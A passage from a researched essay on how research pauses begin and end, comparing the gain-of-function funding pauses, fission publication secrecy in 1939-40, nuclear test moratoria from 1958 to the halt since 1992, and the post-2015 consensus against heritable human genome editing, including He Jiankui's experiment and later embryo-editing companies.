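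NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 1,159 days, but grant proposals to make viruses more dangerous now had to pass an extra review (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). Like the 2013 rules, the 2017 framework required senior officials to review certain kinds of experiment against fixed criteria. The older rules had covered only two bird flus, H5N1 and, from August 2013, H7N9. The new framework covered enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential in general.

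Experts and advisers took about 19 months of the three-year pause to produce their recommendations, and officials took another 19 to turn them into rules that NIH could apply, with a change of president in between. A laboratory that expected to resume work when the scientific review ended would have waited about twice as long as planned.

### The suspension that began in 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order pausing federally funded research that could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. The order gave officials 120 days to develop a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, so the policy was due in early September.

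On 18 June, NIH acted on the order by ending support for such projects in "countries of concern" and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspending the rest until the new policy took effect. In 2014 agency heads could exempt urgent work, but this time NIH refused to consider exceptions, as NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) explains. The government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

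The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It bars federal funding for experiments that seek any of seven outcomes, or run a substantial risk of them, if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can receive funding if an independent body first concludes that it falls outside the ban.

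Even this policy did not end the suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the government will lift the suspension once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days to write the guidance, until 16 January 2027, but a later section gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries as late as 16 November, still described the research as paused. NIH's suspension had lasted 516 days by then.

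Lifting the pause will not restart all 40 projects. Any that fall under the ban will permanently lose federal funding, and the others will need a review, which is expected to take up to 90 days under the policy. Scientists also find it hard to tell which projects belong in which group. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories could shut down research needed for future outbreaks.

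### Why waiting for a review makes a pause longer

| Pause | Number of days announced | What had to happen first | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | 60 for the pause | Governments settle safety conditions | 369 days |
| US funding pause, 2014 | None | Government adopts a new policy | 1,159 days |
| NIH suspension, 2025 | 120 for the new policy | Agencies issue guidance and set up a review body | At least 516 days |

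A pause's end condition determines what happens if nobody acts. Researchers can resume when a fixed-term pause runs out unless someone persuades them to extend it, but a pause that depends on a review lasts until the reviewers finish. Before the WHO meeting, a slow government would have had no effect on the length of the H5N1 pause. Afterwards, every delay in a government's review gave the researchers a reason to keep waiting. In September 2025, the 120-day deadline for the new US policy passed without a policy, and the suspension continued.

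Reviews also tend to gain steps as they go. In 2014 the government asked for a policy, which turned out to require symposia, a risk analysis, recommendations, guidance for departments and then a framework for HHS. In 2025 the policy was missing at first, and later the guidance was. The officials running these steps lose little when one is late, while researchers lose time, staff and sometimes a grant. This probably explains some of the delay, although the questions were also difficult and many agencies had to agree.

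A pause can end before the slowest review does if its participants can leave. The H5N1 researchers waited ten months after the Dutch advisers had approved the precautions in Fouchier's permit, but they stopped waiting for the US a month before its rules came out. Fouchier told reporters that this was because nobody knew how long the US would take. Scientists who depended on NIH grants had to wait anyway, in 2013 and again after 2014. A review therefore almost completely determines how long a funding pause lasts, but it can prolong a voluntary pause only while the participants are willing to wait.

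Three stops in one field are too few to prove this. All three concerned dangerous pathogens, and officials may have taken longer because they were more worried, whatever the end condition. But the other suspected causes explain the end of the 2012 pause less well. The same people led it throughout, and all the original signatories ended it together, so neither a change of leadership nor an early defection ended it. New evidence played some part, because the researchers cited published studies and safety reviews. But they had said in October that the conditions were met in some countries, and the main new event between then and January was NIH's workshop on its draft rules.

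### Did the researchers decide for themselves when to resume?

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the end of the H5N1 pause "premature and irresponsible", CIDRAP reported. He objected that nobody independent had weighed the risks of the research against its benefits, that the WHO and NIH had filled their meetings with hand-picked panellists, and that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had taken part. *Nature* also wrote in an editorial that an independent risk-benefit analysis was still missing after a year, but it credited the pause with better explanations of laboratory precautions and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits.

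Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, objected more narrowly that, after a year, there was still no settled way to share the dangerous details with only the people who needed them. He trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to do the experiments safely, but less careful laboratories might repeat the work, and he warned that "all we have to do is be wrong once".

Governments, more than the researchers' own interests, seem to have decided how long most of the work stopped. The pause would have been shorter if the researchers had resumed as soon as it suited them. Fouchier could have pressed to restart in March 2012, when the Dutch advisers supported him. He and Kawaoka could have restarted the work they were allowed to do in October, when they said publicly that the time had come. Kawaoka also signed a letter that let a rival laboratory start before his own.

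Ebright's criticism is stronger when applied to the question governments had to answer. Participants at the WHO meeting asked authorities to clarify the conditions under which the research would continue. A government could do that by choosing a type of laboratory, without deciding whether the knowledge was worth the risk of the virus escaping. The researchers could meet their own aims just as easily, since they could explain the benefits of their work whether or not anyone was convinced.

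In April 2016, Gryphon Scientific delivered the analysis that Ebright and the *Nature* editorial had asked for, as a report for the funding pause. If the signatories had promised in 2012 to wait for such a study, and it had taken just as long to arrive, they would have paused their work for more than four years. Many would probably have refused to sign. Fouchier and Kawaoka had called even eight months too long, and in 2014 they belonged to the group that doubted whether anyone could do such an analysis accurately.

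## What happens to a pause when a rival refuses or leaves?

No participant in the recombinant DNA or bird flu pauses openly resumed work while the others waited. In nuclear physics, rivals have refused or left several times. A French laboratory refused to keep fission research secret in 1939, and the Americans who had proposed the agreement gave it up within weeks. The Soviet Union left a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1961, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. But American physicists kept their fission results secret from 1940, and the United States stopped testing in 1992 and did not resume when China, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea tested bombs.

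The fission agreements covered only publication, so they were not strictly research pauses. Their members still had to decide whether to hold back when others might get ahead.

### Paris refuses, 1939

A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, a process called fission. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split other nuclei, and this chain reaction might power a city or a bomb. News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Europe to escape the coming war, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might soon send a cable about keeping results out of the journals.

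Szilard first had to persuade his colleagues at Columbia University to accept secrecy. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiments there, answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. By mid-March the Columbia and Paris groups had independently found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller talked Fermi into accepting a majority decision, and Fermi asked the journal to delay printing. They then learned that Joliot's group had just published its own discovery in *Nature*.

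Szilard thought there was still something to keep secret, because nobody had published the number of neutrons released per fission. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help, as did Niels Bohr and a competing group in Washington.

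Joliot refused to join the pause, so he broke no agreement when his group sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission on 7 April. The Columbia physicists soon released their own papers, ending the secrecy after about three weeks.

Accounts of Joliot's motives differ. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, blames a letter that the *Physical Review* printed before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart points to a news release that gave the false impression that the Washington group had already announced the French result. The French also feared losing credit, and with it money for research on nuclear power, and they doubted that everyone would obey a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. Joliot himself told Szilard on 19 April that he agreed with the principle, but that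 other laboratories were working on the question and newspapers had already explained what fission could do. An agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research.

Joliot was right that the plan had a gap, since it left out Germany and the Soviet Union. But much of the harm came from his own paper, which Weart reports convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, three physicists sent two separate letters to government ministries. Official research on nuclear energy followed in both countries.

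### American journals agree, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Publication continued in the neutral US, but Szilard began holding back individual papers. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* not to print his calculations for a nuclear reactor. He also tried to persuade Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Carbon could therefore serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to keep the result secret, and he did.

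Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin turned these favours into a system. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to an April meeting of the National Research Council, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. Under the plan, journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them among a small committee and told the editors whether to print them. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a paper on the first step in making what is now called plutonium, by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had not seen the work's connection with bombs. Protests from as far away as Britain helped Breit win agreement to his plan. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission.

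The war was the most obvious change since 1939. German troops were overrunning France when Breit wrote to the editors, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley replied that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Breit also held an official position, whereas Szilard had written to Paris as a private individual. In *Interview of Gregory Breit* (Weart 1975), Breit recalled that prejudice had kept Szilard off the list of physicists who reviewed the papers.

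The agreement also required less, because only American editors had to cooperate, and most important American physics papers passed through the *Physical Review*. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgement, so the authors could hope to keep the credit. A physicist who kept quiet gave up some recognition but could still read whatever others published. Szilard had made a similar argument in 1939, when he told Fermi that the Americans could read Joliot's results while Joliot could not read theirs.

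The secrecy probably hindered German research. Later in 1940 German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and they turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Fermi's unpublished measurement would have shown them their mistake.

Smyth describes the scheme as "purely voluntary" and says it was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most of the physicists were doing war work and sent the committee hardly any papers. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) traces its end through the letters of John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*. In March 1946 Tate listed 18 withheld papers for publication, including the discovery of plutonium. Their authors wanted them published, and Tate thought the government's account of the bomb had already revealed the contents. A former head of the bomb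 project's declassification committee told him that he had no legal duty to consult anyone, but that it would be prudent. Many of the papers appeared that April, almost six years after the scheme began and eleven months after Germany surrendered.

### The test moratorium of 1958

Pausing alone is riskier when the work is testing bombs, because a country that stops testing also stops learning. The Soviet Union took that risk on 31 March 1958, when it announced that it would stop testing. In his speech *Nuclear Test*, Australia's prime minister, Menzies (1961), pointed out that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and the US was about to start one. The Americans and British carried on testing. In a statement circulated by the United Nations, the Soviet Union complained that stopping might have put it at a disadvantage. By late September it was testing again.

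Governments were under pressure to stop testing because people feared fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions in the atmosphere spread around the world. That summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the network they designed would have 170 control posts and could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

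The day after the Geneva meeting of experts ended, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). The talks opened on 31 October, after all three powers had rushed through a last round of tests. The Soviet Union then tested two more bombs, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said this released the US from its offer, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being" (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*). The Soviet tests stopped, and the moratorium survived because the US chose not to end it over the breach.

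Nobody built the 170 posts, so each side watched the other from a distance with its own instruments, which would detect a large explosion in the atmosphere but might miss a small one underground. US Secretary of State Christian Herter told colleagues in December 1959 that the experts had based their judgment of underground detection largely on a single test, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*. Later American data suggested that the experts had been too optimistic, although Burr and Montford note that those data were misleading. The US wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

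### From a one-year promise to no promise at all

As the talks dragged on, the moratorium came to depend on three different promises. In August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to test unless "the Western Powers" did, in a statement quoted in the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. Britain promised not to test while the talks remained useful, and the US promised least. Time reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, was arguing that the country could not risk falling behind, and the Pentagon kept pressing to resume testing.

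*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959), issued on 29 December, announced that the American commitment would expire two days later. The US would then be free to resume nuclear tests but would give notice first. It did not resume them, and the moratorium lasted another 20 months.

France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. It was unclear from the Soviet pledge whether France counted as one of the Western powers, and the Soviet Union later argued that a NATO member was testing on behalf of its allies. The French tests gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume testing, but they do not explain the timing, since it decided to resume more than a year after the first French test.

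The negotiators agreed on the outline of a treaty in the spring of 1960 and a final agreement seemed close, but the mood worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane on 1 May. The talks resumed in March 1961 under President John F. Kennedy. The Soviet negotiators demanded that three administrators, each with a veto, run the inspection system, although they had earlier accepted a single neutral administrator.

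### Evidence that the Soviet Union prepared early

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and on 1 September it exploded a bomb. The moratorium had lasted 1,033 days, counted from the Soviet test of 3 November 1958. The Soviet Union set off four explosions in the first six days, and Menzies inferred from them that the preparations must have taken a long time.

US intelligence reached the same view on 7 September, in the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). Analysts estimated that Soviet leaders had decided to resume testing in late July and that preparations at the test site had been under way "for many months". They thought the Soviet military wanted to test weapons against missiles and that Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin.

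The experience of Andrei Sakharov, a Soviet physicist who designed bombs, supports the date. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting in July that tests would resume. Sakharov was the only person there to object openly, arguing that the tests would yield little technically and would damage international security.

The analysts described the Soviet work at the test site as contingent and thought Soviet leaders had probably expected the US to resume first, so the early preparation does not prove that the Soviet Union had always meant to cheat. The Americans were preparing too, on a smaller scale. In January 1961 officials asked the Nevada test site to plan for about six underground tests at three to six months' notice, despite having almost no budget for it. The Office of the Historian's *August 1961* records that on 8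 August the White House asked for a standby plan for resuming tests. Both governments could reasonably suspect each other, and the precautions each took would have confirmed the other's suspicions.

On 3 September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban, without inspectors, on tests that produced fallout. The Soviet Union continued testing, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered American underground tests to restart (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). The first took place in mid-September. Tests in the atmosphere took longer to organise and began in late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion. By then the Soviet Union had completed a series of more than 40 tests.

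Kennedy had announced the atmospheric tests in a televised address in March (The White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). He believed that the earlier Soviet tests had not given Moscow superiority, but that their data could help it pull ahead in a second series if the US did not test. He promised never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium", even one in which the US kept its own tests ready. He said that good scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen, and that the US could not keep large laboratories on standby until another country broke its word.

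In August 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance. It still allowed underground tests, the subject of the dispute over inspectors.

### Why each side fears being last

Kennedy also said in that address that a country that refrains from testing cannot match the gains of one that tests, but that the arms race slows if every country refrains. The invented payoffs below illustrate this problem. The first number in each cell is your country's payoff, and the second is its rival's.

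| | Rival holds back | Rival resumes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You resume | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

You do better by resuming, whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, you get 4 instead of 3, and if it resumes, you get 1 instead of 0. The rival reasons the same way, so you both resume and get 1, although you could each have had 3 by staying paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

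The payoff of 4 assumes that the rival never catches up. Suppose it notices and resumes after a third of the period. The first country to resume gets 4 for one third of the time and 1 for the rest, an average of 2. The country caught by surprise gets 0 and then 1, an average of 2/3. Holding back together is now worth more than resuming alone, so neither country has a reason to move first unless it expects the other to do so. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the two choices are worth:

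hold back = 3p + ⅔(1 − p)

resume = 2p + 1(1 − p)

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one quarter. But if the rival needs more than two thirds of the period to react, resuming alone is worth more than 3 and the dilemma returns. Whether a pause is stable can therefore depend on the response window, the time a country has to react before the lead is lost. The response window matters for the same reason in models of an AI pause between the US and China.

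The table leaves out some of what happened in 1961. Khrushchev wanted the world to see his nuclear tests because they were valuable partly as a threat over Berlin. Better monitoring would not have made that threat less useful to him, but it might have reassured both sides in the months before, when each was preparing in case the other resumed testing first.

### A moratorium without an answer, 1985

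Mikhail Gorbachev began another one-sided Soviet halt to nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said it would last until the end of the year, and longer if the US joined. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the US needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and up to date, and that it could not verify a ban well enough. Gorbachev still extended the halt several times, finally to 1 January 1987. In 1986 he also let a private group of American scientists place earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site, a kind of access that Khrushchev had resisted.

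In December 1986 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing after the first American test of the new year. The US tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February. The pause had lasted 569 days, though it was first announced for five months. It ended because its last extension expired without persuading the US to stop testing, which the US had never promised to do. Gorbachev had shown that a country could pause alone for a year and a half, but also that it would not do so indefinitely while its rival kept learning from tests.

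### What the halt since 1992 has that the earlier one lacked

The next halt began as the Cold War was ending. Gorbachev announced another Soviet moratorium in October 1991, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. The US carried out its last test on 23 September 1992. On 2 October President George H. W. Bush signed a law he disliked that stopped American tests for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 more tests, mostly to check safety, and banned them from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. President Bill Clinton extended the halt in July 1993, and the US never carried out any of the 15 tests.

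| Halt | Began | First resumption | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union alone | 31 March 1958 | Late September 1958 | About 6 months |
| US, Britain and Soviet Union | 3 November 1958 | 1 September 1961 | 1,033 days |
| Soviet Union alone | 6 August 1985 | 26 February 1987 | 569 days |
| United States | 2 October 1992 | None by February 2026 | At least 33 years |

Other countries soon gave the US reasons to resume testing. China tested in October 1993, three months after Clinton's extension, and continued until 1996. France carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996 before stopping for good. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which met the exception in the American law, so the law no longer required the US to hold back. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The US still did not resume. The law helped to start the halt, but other reasons must have kept it going after 1998.

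The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, explains some of it. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and the US signed immediately. It can take legal effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and several have not. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, with more than 300 stations that detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles in the air. It detected even North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. The 1958 negotiators designed a similar network but never built it.

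The US also found ways to study its weapons without nuclear tests. Documents from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) show that Sakharov had proposed something similar in the late 1950s, when he urged the Soviet Union to invest in computers so that calculations could replace some tests. Since the 1990s, American laboratories have run detailed simulations of ageing warheads and checked them against data from more than a thousand earlier tests. They also use powerful lasers to recreate some of the conditions inside an explosion, and conduct subcritical experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Every year the laboratory directors report whether the weapons still work.

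In the payoff table, simulation raises the value of holding back while a rival tests. It also gives weapons scientists work to do during a moratorium, which Kennedy had thought impossible. In 1962 he complained that his experts had analysed the data from their last atmospheric tests until they could learn nothing more from them. Bomb designs were changing quickly then, and missing a test series could leave a country behind. By 1992 the US had mature designs and far more test data than any rival, so it would also keep its lead if everyone stopped testing. Simulation works best for weapons close to already tested designs, and it would be a weaker substitute for testing if a country were trying to build something new.

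The end of the Cold War lowered the stakes at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. The tests by China and France suggest that monitoring alone was not decisive, because the US knew about them and still did not resume its own. It probably mattered more that the tests threatened no important American advantage.

President Donald Trump cast doubt on the halt on 30 October 2025, when he wrote on social media that he had ordered the US to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November President Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations to test. In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion in June 2020. The head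 of the treaty's monitoring organisation replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time.

No American explosion had followed by then. The dispute resembles the one over underground tests in 1959. The network can still miss very small explosions, and a government that believes its rivals are conducting them may feel that it is already the only one holding back.

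## Can a scientific consensus hold without anyone to enforce it?

In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit concluded that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. These scientists had no monitoring network and no penalties, whereas governments could detect each other's nuclear tests and respond to them. He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, went ahead anyway, and the world learned of the resulting twins in November 2018. Scientists widely condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. By late 2026 nobody else had announced such a birth, although several companies had said they wanted to edit embryos.

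### What the 2015 summit asked for

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. The usual tool is CRISPR, in which a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. Scientists then try to make the cell repair the cut with a sequence they supply. Doctors already use CRISPR on cells that patients do not pass on to their children, and US regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023.

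Embryos are harder to edit safely. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), the enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and the repair sometimes deletes DNA. The edit may also reach only some of an embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so an embryo can pass the test while its other cells carry a harmful error.

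The US, British and Chinese science academies hosted the 2015 summit in Washington. David Baltimore, an organiser of the Asilomar conference, chaired the summit's twelve-member committee, which also included Paul Berg. The committee's closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of heritable editing until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Regulators would also have to oversee the work. The committee judged that no proposed use yet met these criteria.

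The committee wanted laboratories to continue basic research, including editing embryos, as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

The summit committee did not declare a formal moratorium. Its statement does not contain the word, and nobody signed a promise to comply. The committee set no end date, offering only to revisit the question regularly, and did not explain who would decide whether society had reached a consensus. It acknowledged that each nation had the authority to regulate within its own borders. BioCentury's *A meeting about a meeting* (2015) reported that the summit stopped short of recommending a ban. The arrangement still fits Herzog and Parson's looser definition of a moratorium, because the committee clearly meant the restriction to be conditional. It counts here as a voluntary pause with no announced term.

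### How He Jiankui read the guidance

In February 2017 the US academies published a report concluding that clinical trials of heritable editing could be ethical after more research and under certain conditions. Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who had served on the 2015 committee, objected that the academies had moved the practice from "irresponsible" to "permissible" in 14 months (Baylis (2017), in *Human Germline Genome Editing*). According to a commentary collected by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, the report effectively lifted the 2015 moratorium.

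The biophysicist He Jiankui also cited the report, then a month old, to reassure a hospital's reviewers in an ethics application from March 2017, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reports that two couples came to He's university in Shenzhen on 10 June to discuss taking part.

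He Jiankui's experiment did not meet the report's conditions. The academies had limited any trials to preventing serious disease where no reasonable alternative existed. The embryos had no disease to correct. He Jiankui wanted to make the children resistant to HIV, which their fathers carried, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing the sperm.

The academies nevertheless accepted that their guidance had been too loose. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist on the 2017 panel, said some members had discussed the need for more detailed guidelines. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, said "we can't leave things as they were in 2017". Both remarks appear in SP Foundation's *For rules on creating CRISPR babies from edited embryos* (2019). Clearer rules would have made the application harder to defend only if the reviewers had checked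 it against them.

### Who knew, and what happened next

MIT Technology Review revealed the trial on 25 November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong. He Jiankui then announced in online videos that twin girls had been born, and presented the work at the summit.

Cohen reported that a public relations specialist whom He Jiankui had hired later listed five dozen people outside the study who had known about or suspected the experiment. According to RNZ (2019), they included leading scientists in China and the US, business executives and at least one Chinese politician. Sentinel Colorado reported that three Stanford scientists, William Hurlbut, Matthew Porteus and Stephen Quake, had been in extensive contact with He Jiankui. Some confidants had doubted that the experiment would happen, and others had raised concerns without effect. China's health commission and academy of sciences,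 and He Jiankui's own university, said they had not known about it.

The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy with gene-edited babies before the public did. Mello objected but remained an adviser to He Jiankui's biotechnology company (Choi and Marchione, 2019, *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*).

More than 17 months passed between the meeting with the couples and the first public report. In the 1977 insulin case, there was a responsible NIH office, though it took seven months to learn of a breach. Here, a colleague worried about He Jiankui's plan had no obvious place to report a foreign scientist who might or might not go through with it. Scientists who had stayed silent later pointed to this uncertainty (Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*). Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International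 Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, proposed creating a place to report such plans. This seems more useful than another statement of principle, since so many people already knew and had no way to act.

At the Hong Kong summit, Baltimore, speaking personally, called the case "a failure of self-regulation". The organising committee's statement the next day condemned the experiment but began to describe how a later one might be acceptable. It omitted Baltimore's judgment and proposed a "translational pathway" towards clinical use, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Scandal and the Summit*.

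At the end of 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, then about $430,000, for illegal medical practice. The case also revealed the birth of a third edited child, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. The scientists' consensus had no legal force, so in a country with weaker medical laws, He might have lost only his reputation and his job.

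A government also responded to the next person who openly planned such an experiment. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for use in pregnancies. Russia's health ministry said clinical use would be "premature", according to the National Academies' *One Year After Hong Kong Summit*.

### Would a fixed term have helped?

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable editing. The group included Eric Lander, Baylis and Berg, who had helped write the 2015 statement, and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. The signatories wanted governments to commit voluntarily while an international framework was worked out, and suggested that five years "might be appropriate" (Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable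 gene editing* (2019)). Francis Collins, then director of NIH, supported the call.

Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, criticised the call, as The Hastings Center notes. Later that year she argued in *Science* that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that the field needed regulation. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes another objection, that a moratorium would not have stopped someone who worked in secret and was already defying what most scientists had agreed.

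That is probably true of He Jiankui, since somebody willing to deceive a hospital will ignore a second appeal as easily as the first. It is a weaker argument against a moratorium in general. A company that needs investors, patients and a clinic cannot hide as easily, and a promise by governments would have given their regulators a reason to stop such a company. The proposed five-year term was a greater weakness. Starting in March 2019, it would have ended in March 2024, about a year before a group of start-ups began to announce their plans.

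The academies wrote more detailed criteria instead. Their international commission reported in 2020 that it was "difficult to envision" a way to confirm, before a pregnancy, that every cell in an embryo had been edited correctly. In 2023 the organisers of a third summit repeated that neither the safety evidence nor the public debate was sufficient.

In May 2025, three organisations working on cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few patients who would need the technique as other therapies improved, and no global ethical consensus (ISCT (2025)). They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade", so the moratorium could end before that research was finished. That November, in response to commercial plans, they repeated the call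 in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

By August 2026, Smith and Hunt (2026) were arguing in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against clinical use for "at least the next 10 years". Counted from then, the wait would last until at least 2036, rather than 2035. If supporters restate the term each year, it works much like the open-ended condition of 2015, except that it also gives companies a date to plan for.

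### The companies

Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, founded what NPR (2025) described as the first company to publicly announce plans for gene-edited babies. The company, first named Manhattan Project and later Manhattan Genomics, closed by March 2026 after what Tie called "co-founder conflict". A second company, Bootstrap Bio, had made intelligence part of its pitch and considered trials on adults in a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. It stopped operating in late 2025, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

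Two other companies remained. Preventive, founded by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, has raised about $30 million and says it will first find out whether embryo editing can be safe (KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*). The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments outside the US, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. Tie's new company, Origin Genomics, says it will work only in the US, under independent ethics review, on severe inherited diseases. In September 2026 it was still testing its methods on cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

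In June 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University also reported editing human embryos with base editing, a newer form of CRISPR that does not cut through both strands of DNA. The embryos had no large deletions, but most were mosaics, and they survived only when the researchers delivered the editing tool as a protein. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among US academic laboratories. Researchers in China had used base editing on embryos since 2017. The Columbia experiment did not breach the 2015 statement, which had encouraged laboratory studies, but it may make a breach easier. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for fertility patients, will support the next stage of the research, according to Zimmer (2026).

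Suppliers restrain some companies. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and another precise method, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. An enzyme company enclosed a similar notice with a shipment in 1974, but a licence is a contract that the licensor can enforce in court.

### A US law that expires every year

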